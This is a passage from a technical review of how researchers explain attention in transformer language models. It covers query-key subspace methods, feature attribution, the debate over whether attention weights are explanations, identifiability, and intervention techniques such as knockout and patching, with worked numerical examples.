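2. Do the same for keys that do not match: C⁻ = E[q kᵀ | no match].
3. Subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever the two kinds of keys have in common cancels out.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as ΔC = U Σ Vᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the queries, the columns of V are the corresponding directions in the keys, and Σ contains the strength of each pair.

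The estimated rank, or how many dimensions the feature occupies, is the number of pairs of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Together, these directions form a query-key subspace. Lee and colleagues call the method contrastive covariance, although they do not subtract the averages of q and k, as a true covariance would.

An example with two-entry vectors shows how the shared part cancels out. Suppose the query for "fruit" is (2, 1), the average fruit key is (3, 5) and the average key of other items is (1, 5).

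| | 2 × first key entry | 2 × second key entry | 1 × first key entry | 1 × second key entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit key (3, 5) | 6 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Other key (1, 5) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Difference | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The dot products are 11 and 7. The 5 at the end of each key raises both scores equally, so it drops out of the difference and can't explain why the head attends more to fruit. The difference, written as a matrix, has rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), and the decomposition gives one pair of directions, (0.89, 0.45) for the queries and (1, 0) for the keys.

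Lee and colleagues tested the method on a single attention head that they trained on artificial data, where they knew which two features determined the match. The method found the correct number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it did not, the two features shared directions and the estimates were wrong. Swapping both features between two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other.

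They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct. They wrote 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then ask for the items from one category, and picked the three heads that most favoured the requested items. In Llama, the matrices for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1, meaning one direction per category.

This rank may say more about the calculation than about the head. The average of q kᵀ equals the average query times the average key, plus a term for how the two vary together. Prompts about fruit all ask much the same thing, so that extra term is probably small, and then

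ΔC ≈ E[q] (E[k⁺] − E[k⁻])ᵀ

where k⁺ is a matching key and k⁻ one that does not match. A column times a row always has rank 1. The method would therefore find one direction even if the head distinguished fruits from other items in several ways, and that direction would simply be the difference between the average fruit key and the average of the rest.

### Moving attention by changing the category

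The intervention is stronger evidence than the rank. In 1,000 new prompts with five categories each, Lee and colleagues took a token from the requested category and a random token from another one. They exchanged only the part of the two keys that lies in the subspace of the five category directions:

k₁′ = k₁ + P(k₂ − k₁)  k₂′ = k₂ + P(k₁ − k₂)

Here P projects a vector onto the subspace. A key in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 entries, so the exchange leaves 123 dimensions unchanged. The exchange shifted attention from one token to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more than exchanging a random five-dimensional part did. But some of the attention stayed on the original token, so the head must also respond to something outside the subspace. Lee and colleagues ran the same experiment on filter heads in Qwen.

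Word identity is a much less likely explanation here than when whole keys are swapped, because most of each key is unchanged. The category directions come from averages over many words, so features specific to "peach" or "apple" should largely cancel out. This result is good evidence that an encoded category can steer attention as the preprint's explanation requires.

The comparison with random directions is fairly easy to pass, though. On average, a random five-dimensional subspace contains about 4% of the squared difference between two keys, while the method selects category directions because the keys differ along them. A harder test would swap five directions that are unrelated to category but along which the keys differ just as much. The result also concerns three heads that the researchers chose for attending to the requested category. Lei and Cooper's map averages over all heads in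 a layer, so even a strong effect in a few heads might explain little of the map.

### Order of mention and the word itself

Category is no help when all the candidates belong to the same one. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", Pete and Ann are both people, and the model has to know which name goes with "pie". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways in which language models could find the answer:

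- **Positional.** "Pie" belongs to the second pair, so the model retrieves the name in the second pair.
- **Lexical.** The model retrieves whatever the text links to the word "pie".
- **Reflexive.** An earlier step has already found that the answer is "Ann", and the model uses a pointer to "Ann" to retrieve it.

The causal mask makes something like the reflexive mechanism necessary. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the hidden state of "Ann" cannot contain information from "pie", and a search for a token marked with "pie" would not find "Ann".

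To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers used pairs of prompts for which each predicts a different answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the Ann question into the run on the Tim question:

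| Mechanism | Information in the copied state | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

The nine models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, used all three mechanisms, in a mix that depended on where the answer was in the list. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma 2 2B's answer when it was at the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour when it was in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. A combination of all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

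Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured answers, so their results do not show whether order and word identity affect the attention weights themselves. Lee and colleagues tested this with contrastive covariance. They wrote prompts describing nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular object. In Llama 3.1 8B, nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

For order of mention, they compared the box whose place in the list matched the requested object's with the other boxes. For word identity, they copied each prompt and changed the object in the box, for example from jam to a pen. Order usually took up two or three dimensions in a head, and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two keys moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

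The initial vector of a box's letter contains no information about which object is in the box, so earlier layers must have added it. Their output therefore influences attention here. But this information is a record of the current text, and a model could encode the same record for invented words it knows nothing about. An experiment that shows only that earlier layers influence attention does not distinguish such a record from stored conceptual knowledge.

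A head may also select a token strictly because of its position, for example because it is the previous token. Position seems to matter little for filter heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues saved these heads' queries before the model applied the rotation that encodes position, and the queries still worked when transplanted to new positions.

### Splitting a score into parts

A subspace can also show how much each feature contributes to one particular score. For a fixed set of keys, the score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into parts splits the score as well. Lee and colleagues take the part of the query that lies in the subspace for order, then the part of the remainder that lies in the subspace for word identity, and keep what is left:

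q = q_order + q_word + q_rest
sⱼ = sⱼ(order) + sⱼ(word) + sⱼ(rest)

Suppose this gives the following for two boxes:

| | Order | Word identity | Rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Other box | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

A score difference of 2.5 gives the correct box about twelve times as much attention as the other one, since exp(2.5) ≈ 12. The rest makes up a quarter of the correct box's score, but it is slightly larger for the other box. Explaining a selection therefore requires comparing the parts across tokens, not just finding the largest part at the selected token.

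In Lee and colleagues' example head, word identity contributed more than order, though they note that this could be because word identity had more dimensions. Part of each score remained unexplained. Splitting the scores also revealed errors that were not visible in the final attention weights, such as a contribution from order that favoured the wrong box. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which one comes first, because the shared part counts towards that one. The researcher also has to know in advance which features to look for.

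### Attributing scores to learned features

Methods that trace how information moves through a model have mostly treated its attention weights as given. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, still does so and leaves explaining the weights to future work. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the weights in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku without choosing the features beforehand.

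They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large stock, plus an error. Each component is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is active. If the features at the query's position are x₁, x₂, … and those at the key's position are y₁, y₂, …, the score before scaling is

s = Σₘ Σₙ (xₘ W_Q) · (yₙ W_K) + terms for biases and errors

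Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations of features raised or lowered the score.

One prompt from Kamath and colleagues mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because a feature marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. They reduced this feature only where the heads computed their attention scores, without changing what the heads passed on from "Sally". Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, so the change must have come from the attention. The information that Sally is an aunt also came from the text, through an earlier head that attended from "Sally" to "Aunt".

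Stored knowledge plays a part in Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice example. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, Haiku chooses the letter for 1945. Features that mark a correct answer are active at "1945" and attract attention from the end of the prompt. To test this, they weakened the features in the keys of the correct option and added them to those of a wrong one, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

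Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the preprint's explanation. The prompt doesn't say when the war ended, so the model has to use what it learned in training. The result is present at the key token before the final position attends to it. How the model arrives at the "correct answer" features is less clear, because the error terms hide much of their input. The example is also a single question in one specific format, and the heads attend more strongly to correct answers when the model has to choose between options.

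Another example suggests that knowledge can steer attention without being encoded beforehand. When the prompt asks for a yes or no on whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the colour fits. Another group attends from the colour word to "banana" when the colour does not fit, as with "red". Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no.

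The researchers found that the heads' own query and key matrices give the pair "banana" and "yellow" a high score. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of that. At least part of the knowledge that bananas are yellow therefore seems to be in the weights of the head that attends. If so, attention to "banana" reflects something the model knows, even if no earlier layer has encoded it in the hidden states for this text.

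The method explains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The error terms can be large, and the published formula leaves out the rotation for position. Other heads also compensate for an intervention. To change what Haiku does with "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to adjust about 3% to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

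*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) accounts for the competition between tokens. It removes one feature from the input to either the queries or the keys, recomputes the attention weights, and measures how far the whole pattern has changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This gives the size of a feature's effect but not its meaning, and the method applies to simplified heads trained to stand in for a model's own.

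### Sparse maps, rules and singular vectors

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every pair of positions. Each gate is either open or closed, with a probability that depends on the query and the key. They trained the model further to keep as few gates open as possible while predicting text almost as well as before.

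After additional training to make its attention sparse, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links between positions, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. Explaining a sparse model's behaviour on a given task required up to four times fewer heads. A closed gate passes on nothing, so a head with no good match no longer has to attend to the first token. But a sparse map doesn't show whether an open link depends on meaning, position or word identity. The additional training may also have changed how the model solves a task, so an explanation of the sparse version might not hold for the original.

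*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes attention in GPT-2 small with rules about pairs of tokens. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English". Another rule makes an exception for Montreal. The head attends to the city's name, and the value vector then makes "English" less likely. For most features in the heads' output, around 100 promoting rules gave a good description.

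In the first layer, such a rule can refer directly to words. One feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If", which requires no concept. The rules fit less well in higher layers, including the intermediate layers where Lei and Cooper saw attention to key tokens rise. They also leave out the part of the hidden states that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Friedman and colleagues point out that the features that attract attention need not be the ones a head passes on. If a head responds to an adjective directly before the current word, position may determine the attention while the value vector carries the meaning. The same could happen at "is" in Lei and Cooper's template.

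The weights of a head offer a way to search for features without a chosen concept or a trained autoencoder. Queries and keys enter the score only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ, and the score before scaling becomes

s = Σₖ σₖ (hᵢ · uₖ)(hⱼ · vₖ)

Each term is large only if the query token's hidden state has a strong component along uₖ and the key token's has one along vₖ. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) used such low-dimensional features to trace what one part of a model writes into a token and a later head reads. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why these directions should correspond to features.

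In a small artificial model where the features could be observed directly, the directions lined up with the feature pairs that the head had to match. If the same is true of real models, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a token. Franco and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. In the relevant heads of Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough. Randomly rotating the directions removed this effect, so a few large strengths (σₖ) could not explain it alone. The largest terms often belonged to the directions with the smallest σₖ.

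A small number of terms suggests that a head responds to few features, but does not show which ones. Franco and colleagues did not examine the features in the real models. A direction found in this way could represent "chemical element", "second name in the sentence" or a mixture of the two.

### Keys from much earlier layers

Heads that demonstrably respond to a category could still owe nothing to the intermediate layers, because the category might have been available from the start. One control would settle this for a given head. Suppose a head in layer 16 attends strongly from "is" to "magnesium". Its key comes from the hidden state of "magnesium" after layer 15. The control computes the key from a much earlier state instead, for example the one after layer 2, and keeps the query and all the value vectors as they were:

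sᵢⱼ′ = qᵢ · (hⱼᵐ W_K) / √d

Here m is the number of the earlier layer, and the model applies its usual rotation for position. If the attention to "magnesium" hardly changes, the head can select that token without anything layers 3 to 15 added there, even if a probe finds a lot of chemical information at that token. Repeating the calculation for every m would show at which layer the key becomes good enough for the head to select the token. If that happens as soon as the model has joined the pieces of the name, word identity or a category available that early would be sufficient. If it happens only once the element's properties are readable, the preprint's explanation becomes more plausible.

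A drop in attention would be harder to interpret. The matrix W_K in layer 16 developed during training for states from layer 15, and early states may store the same information in a different format. Lee and colleagues' projection could help to separate the two possibilities:

k′ = k_early + P(k_late − k_early)

This test adds only the category part of the later key to the early key. If adding it restores the attention, and an equally large change in other directions does not, then the early key drew less attention because it lacked the category.

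The first token needs separate treatment. Replacing its key with one from before it became an attention sink could remove the sink, which would increase the attention to every other token, including "magnesium". To avoid this, one could leave the first token's key unchanged or compare the scores before the softmax.

Sen Sharma and colleagues similarly turned a filter head into a classifier. They collected its queries for 16 classes, such as animals and vehicles, and applied its key matrix to hidden states of 238 objects, taken from different layers. They predicted the class whose query gave the highest score, which worked well without any training. If this works with states from an early layer, the head can already distinguish a fruit from a vehicle at that layer. But the classifier compares classes for one object, whereas attention in a prompt depends on how several objects score against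 the same query.

The freezing experiments on factual recall also answer part of this question, because they made later layers compute their keys for the subject from early states. Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that such keys are often good enough for LLaMA 3.1 8B to retrieve the information for its answer, while Geva and colleagues' results suggest that they often aren't for the older GPT-2. Both experiments also froze the values, so neither shows whether the heads still selected the subject as strongly as before. Freezing only the keys and recording the attention weights would show this.

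## Do attention weights show which information is used?

Attention weights show how a head mixes the value vectors it receives. But a token's weight may be much higher or lower than its effect on the answer would suggest. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" tested attention in recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads text word by word.

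### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a model's output. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the model made its prediction from the weighted sum.

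They compared the weights with two other measures of importance. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Attention agreed only weakly with gradients (an average τ between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset) and with leave-one-out (0.05 to 0.44).

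Long texts contain many unimportant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. But τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.48–0.84 with a simpler network that processes each word separately, so this noise is probably not the main cause of the low values. Jain and Wallace suspected the cause was the BiLSTM's hidden states, each of which can contain information from every word in the text.

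Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", and the model gave a clearly negative score of 0.01. Other weights that favoured "was" gave the same score, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Many of these weights came close to the maximum possible Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals, which is ln 2, or about 0.69.

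Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted from a hospital summary that a patient had diabetes, altering the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive in such cases.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces each film review, on average 179 tokens long, to a single number, so many different weightings will give the same result.

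They therefore trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They also tested whether a model that sees each word without its context could use attention weights from another model. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The Diabetes and Anaemia datasets contain hospital summaries, and the SST and IMDb datasets contain film reviews.

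| Model | Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single words | all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single words | learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single words | from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Single words | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

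The single-word model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter. On two news datasets, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets because attention can't explain predictions that don't require it.

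The adversary's results support both sides. On IMDb it scored 0.905, as good as the original, so a trained model can reach the same predictions with very different attention weights. But the single-word model did poorly when given the adversary's weights. Both results make sense if hidden states mix information from different words. The adversary can then receive information about "waste" by attending to "was", while the single-word model receives only "was".

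Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. The preprint's explanation of the periodic-table map relies on the weights being faithful, because it is a claim about the model's internal process.

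### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Some of these results probably overstate the problem for language models. A BiLSTM has already mixed the words before its only attention layer, so making the attention weights equal often does little harm. In a transformer, information can move between positions only through attention, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens instead of two classes, so there should be fewer ways to change all its attention weights without changing its output.

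A transformer has many heads and layers, so any one of them matters less. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports that Pruthi and colleagues manipulated the attention of transformers with only a small loss of performance.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a language model responds to instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether the model obeyed or used the word anyway. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads might still have differed.

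Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion, though again without testing transformers. They asked whether the hidden states with the highest weights also have the most mutual information with the output, meaning that knowing those states reduces uncertainty about the output the most. They grouped hidden states by attention rank across all texts, estimated the mutual information for each rank, and compared the attention and mutual information rankings using a version of τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

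The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, but 0.45 for dot-product attention, which is closer to what transformers use. The ranking was also less reliable when the weights were nearly equal. This is a reason not to interpret small differences in a map like Lei and Cooper's in layers where attention is spread evenly.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test on adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and τ fell by no more than 0.09, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the original model and the adversary attend to different words, so if both pass, the test does not show which words were responsible. Like a probe, mutual information can't show what the model uses.

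### Several sets of weights, one output

Even within a single attention head, different weights can give the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give an output of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, although the first set favours the middle token and the other favours the outer two.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that this always happens when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries. They call such weights non-identifiable, meaning that one cannot work them out from the head's output. To see why, write one position's weights as a row a, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors multiplied by W_O. The head's output is

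output = a T

If the text has n tokens and a value vector has d entries, the rank of T is at most d. When n is greater than d, some non-zero row x satisfies x T = 0, so a + x gives the same output as a. In the example, x is any non-zero multiple of (1, −2, 1).

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of x must sum to 0. Naim and Asher (2024) point out in *On explaining with attention matrices* that such an x always exists when n is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of x keeps them positive.

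This argument hardly affects Lei and Cooper's map, because their prompts are far shorter than 128 tokens and the value vectors in Llama-3-8B have 128 entries. Alternative weights would exist only if the value vectors happened to be linearly dependent. For long documents, however, the argument applies to every head.

Even when attention weights are non-identifiable, the same model always computes the same weights for the same text. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that Brunner and colleagues analyze only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them. Queries and keys limit which weights a head can produce, so identifiability also depends on the length of the key vectors. The paper proposes shorter keys or longer value vectors to make weights easier to identify.

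Brunner and colleagues' own remedy, effective attention, removes the part of a that has no influence on the output. The result need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher proposed a different projection, which they call efficient attention and which does preserve the sum. For the values 0, 1 and 2, the methods give:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
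| Effective attention | 0 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Efficient attention | 0.82 | 0.33 | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The last row is a counterexample to Naim and Asher's claimed theorem that efficient attention never contains negative weights and is therefore always a probability distribution. Their other main result, that two sets of weights giving the same head output have the same efficient attention, still holds.

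That result doesn't settle the dispute with Jain and Wallace, which was about weights that give the same prediction. Different head outputs can lead to the same prediction, because later parts of the model may map them to the same result. Naim and Asher tested their method on Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent models and report that the original and adversarial weights had nearly the same efficient attention. But Wen and colleagues, who worked from the same original code, used hidden states with 256 entries. If Naim and Asher did too, most of their texts were short enough for the projection to leave the weights unchanged, so it could not have made the two sets of weights more alike.

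They also tested whether changing the efficient attention changes the predictions, by replacing each weight a with 1 − a. The predictions changed, but in a text of 179 tokens the new weights add up to 178, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. The change in predictions may therefore say little about what happens when a head attends to different words.

### Small weights on long value vectors

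A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token's contribution depends on both. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that a token adds to the head's output:

contribution of token j = ‖aⱼ vⱼ W_O‖

The three-token example from the beginning had attention weights of 0.19, 0.05 and 0.77. Suppose that the value vectors have lengths of 10, 1 and 0.5, and that W_O leaves them unchanged. The last column shows how far the head's output moves if attention knockout blocks the token.

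| Token | Value vector | Attention weight | Weighted length | Change if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0.19 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.38 | 6.18 |

Token 3 has four times the weight of token 1 but contributes only a fifth as much. Attention sinks are a common example, since they have high weights but usually short value vectors. A key token could instead have a low weight and a long value vector. Since Lei and Cooper measured only weights, their map can't show whether the element contributes more in the middle layers than in the later ones.

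Blocking gives a different order again. Without token 3, the softmax divides its 0.77 among the other two, and the weight of token 1 rises from 0.19 to 0.80. Its long value vector then dominates the output. In general, if o is the normal output and W_O again leaves vectors unchanged, blocking token j moves the output by

aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × ‖o − vⱼ‖

The effect of blocking a token thus depends on how much its value vector vⱼ differs from the output o, not on the vector's length. If vⱼ equals o, blocking the token leaves o unchanged, whatever the token's attention weight.

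The length of a contribution is also an imperfect measure of use. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), their contributions cancel out, although each is long. And a long contribution has no effect on the answer if the later layers don't respond to its direction.

### Which tokens can a model afford to forget?

The difference between weight and contribution matters in practice when running language models. The software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the text. One way to save memory is to drop the least important tokens. Cache compression therefore tests any measure of importance, because a good measure should identify tokens that the model can do without.

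A rule for choosing which tokens to keep in the cache could rank them by attention weight alone, or by weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. The second ranking measures contribution better, but it might lead to dropping an attention sink. A sink with a weight of 0.90 and a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, yet removing it would make the other tokens' weights grow tenfold, because the weights must sum to 1. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-13B broke down when its cache lost the first four tokens, which shows how much damage this can do.

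A fair comparison of the two rules would keep the first few tokens under both, reduce the cache to the same size, and measure how well the model still predicts text. If the second rule did better, value length would add useful information about the remaining tokens. Even then, the test would only show which tokens the model can do without, and a token could be removable because another token contains the same information.

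### Attending to a position is not attending to its word

Hidden states after the first layer mix information from several tokens, so a high weight on "magnesium" in Lei and Cooper's map could reflect retrieval of the attribute "group" as well as the element.

Pascual and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,800 short texts. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each head's output depends on the hidden states it receives and on the original input words. For the hidden states, the estimates agreed closely with the attention weights, with an average correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For the input words, the average correlation fell below 0.5 in most heads after only four layers, and the median over heads was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

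The close agreement with hidden states comes partly from how the gradient is calculated. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient of aⱼ hⱼ W_V with respect to hⱼ depends only on aⱼ and W_V, not on the length of the value vector. The result therefore doesn't show that differences in value length are unimportant. The low agreement with input words is better evidence, because it shows how quickly a map stops describing which words a head uses.

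Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input words, called attention rollout. It treats attention weights as the proportions in which hidden states combine, and multiplies them through the layers. To account for the old hidden state that each layer keeps, it first replaces the attention map W with

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

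where I is the identity matrix. Half of each new hidden state thus comes from the same position.

For example, suppose a model has two layers and a text has three tokens. In layer 1, position 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while position 3 gives the tokens 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After the adjustment, the hidden states consist of these shares:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
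| Position 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In layer 2, position 3 gives the three positions weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The share of token 1 in the result is

0.05 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

The same calculation gives token 2 a share of 0.27 and token 3 a share of 0.50. In the layer 2 map, position 2 receives eight times as much attention as position 1, but rollout gives tokens 1 and 2 almost equal shares because position 2 had already taken in much of token 1.

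Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between these effects and the raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. With rollout, the correlation rose steadily from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last.

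On a compressed version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, both methods correlated poorly with gradients, at around 0.1 at every depth, and rollout was only slightly better in the upper layers. Rollout also ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with a causal mask it is biased towards early tokens and needs a correction. Attention sinks are a further problem in Llama, since rollout would count a weight of 0.90 on the first token as 90% of the information.

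### What the rest of the layer does

Rollout assumes an equal split between old and new information. Without the old hidden state, the share of token 1 in the example would be 0.75 instead of 0.24. In a real model, the balance can differ between layers and positions. If a head adds a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 50, it will hardly change that state, even with a weight of 0.9 on a key token.

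The feed-forward part can also strengthen or cancel what attention adds. Suppose attention to "gold" adds 2 units in a direction that promotes "Au", and the feed-forward part then adds −1.5 in the same direction. Only 0.5 remains, but the attention map is the same as if all 2 units had remained.

A method called value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, runs the rest of the layer as usual, and measures how far each position's hidden state moves. Measured at a single head's output, the change would equal the token's weighted length, as in the table with the three value vectors. Measuring after the whole layer also accounts for the old hidden state and the response of the feed-forward part.

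Value zeroing could show whether the element and the attribute in Lei and Cooper's prompts affect the hidden state at "is" most in the layers where they receive the most attention. But it would cover only one layer at a time, so a change that has no effect in later layers would count as much as one that determines the answer.

### Measuring use by intervention

Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires changing something inside the model and checking whether its output changes. Early experiments suggested that attention weights predict such effects poorly. Pascual and colleagues report that Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero in 2019 and found that gradients indicated a word's importance better than the weights did.

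Attention knockout and activation patching measure more directly which information a model uses. Knockout removes a connection to test whether it is necessary. Patching inserts a correct hidden state into a run that would otherwise fail, to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. If two heads can each supply the answer, restoring one of them may be enough even though removing it may change nothing.

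**Freed attention.** A knockout can mislead because blocking attention to one token shifts its weight to others. In the table of value vectors, blocking token 3 had by far the largest effect, but almost all of it came from the extra weight on token 1. Geva and colleagues had a similar problem, and their largest effect shrank when they stopped blocking the first token. One solution is to set the value vector to zero instead of blocking attention. This leaves the attention weights unchanged but makes the head's output smaller than usual. Replacing the value vector with an average one would disturb the output less.

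Other heads may make up for a missing connection, as they did in Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" example. Keeping the other heads' attention fixed isolates the direct effect of an intervention, while letting it change gives the total effect. Researchers need to state which one they measured. It also helps to record the answer's score as well as whether the model got it right. If two heads each add 3 to the score of "Au", and "Au" leads by 4, removing one head leaves the answer unchanged but cuts its lead to 1.

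An intervention can also put the model in a state that no normal text would produce. The model may then fail because of the disturbance rather than because it lacks the information. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) raises both this problem and the problem of compensation for tests that remove words from the input. Patching from a prompt that differs in a single word reduces the risk because every vector comes from a normal text. But the combination of vectors can still be abnormal, for instance if one layer contains information about gold and the next about silver.

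A useful control is to intervene on a different token with the same attention weight. If blocking "magnesium" in the middle layers does more harm than blocking an equally attended but irrelevant word, the content of "magnesium" probably matters. If both do the same harm, it may come from the disturbance itself. *LayerCake* found that blocking punctuation reduced accuracy more than blocking content words, a result that would need this kind of control.

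### What attention maps are good for

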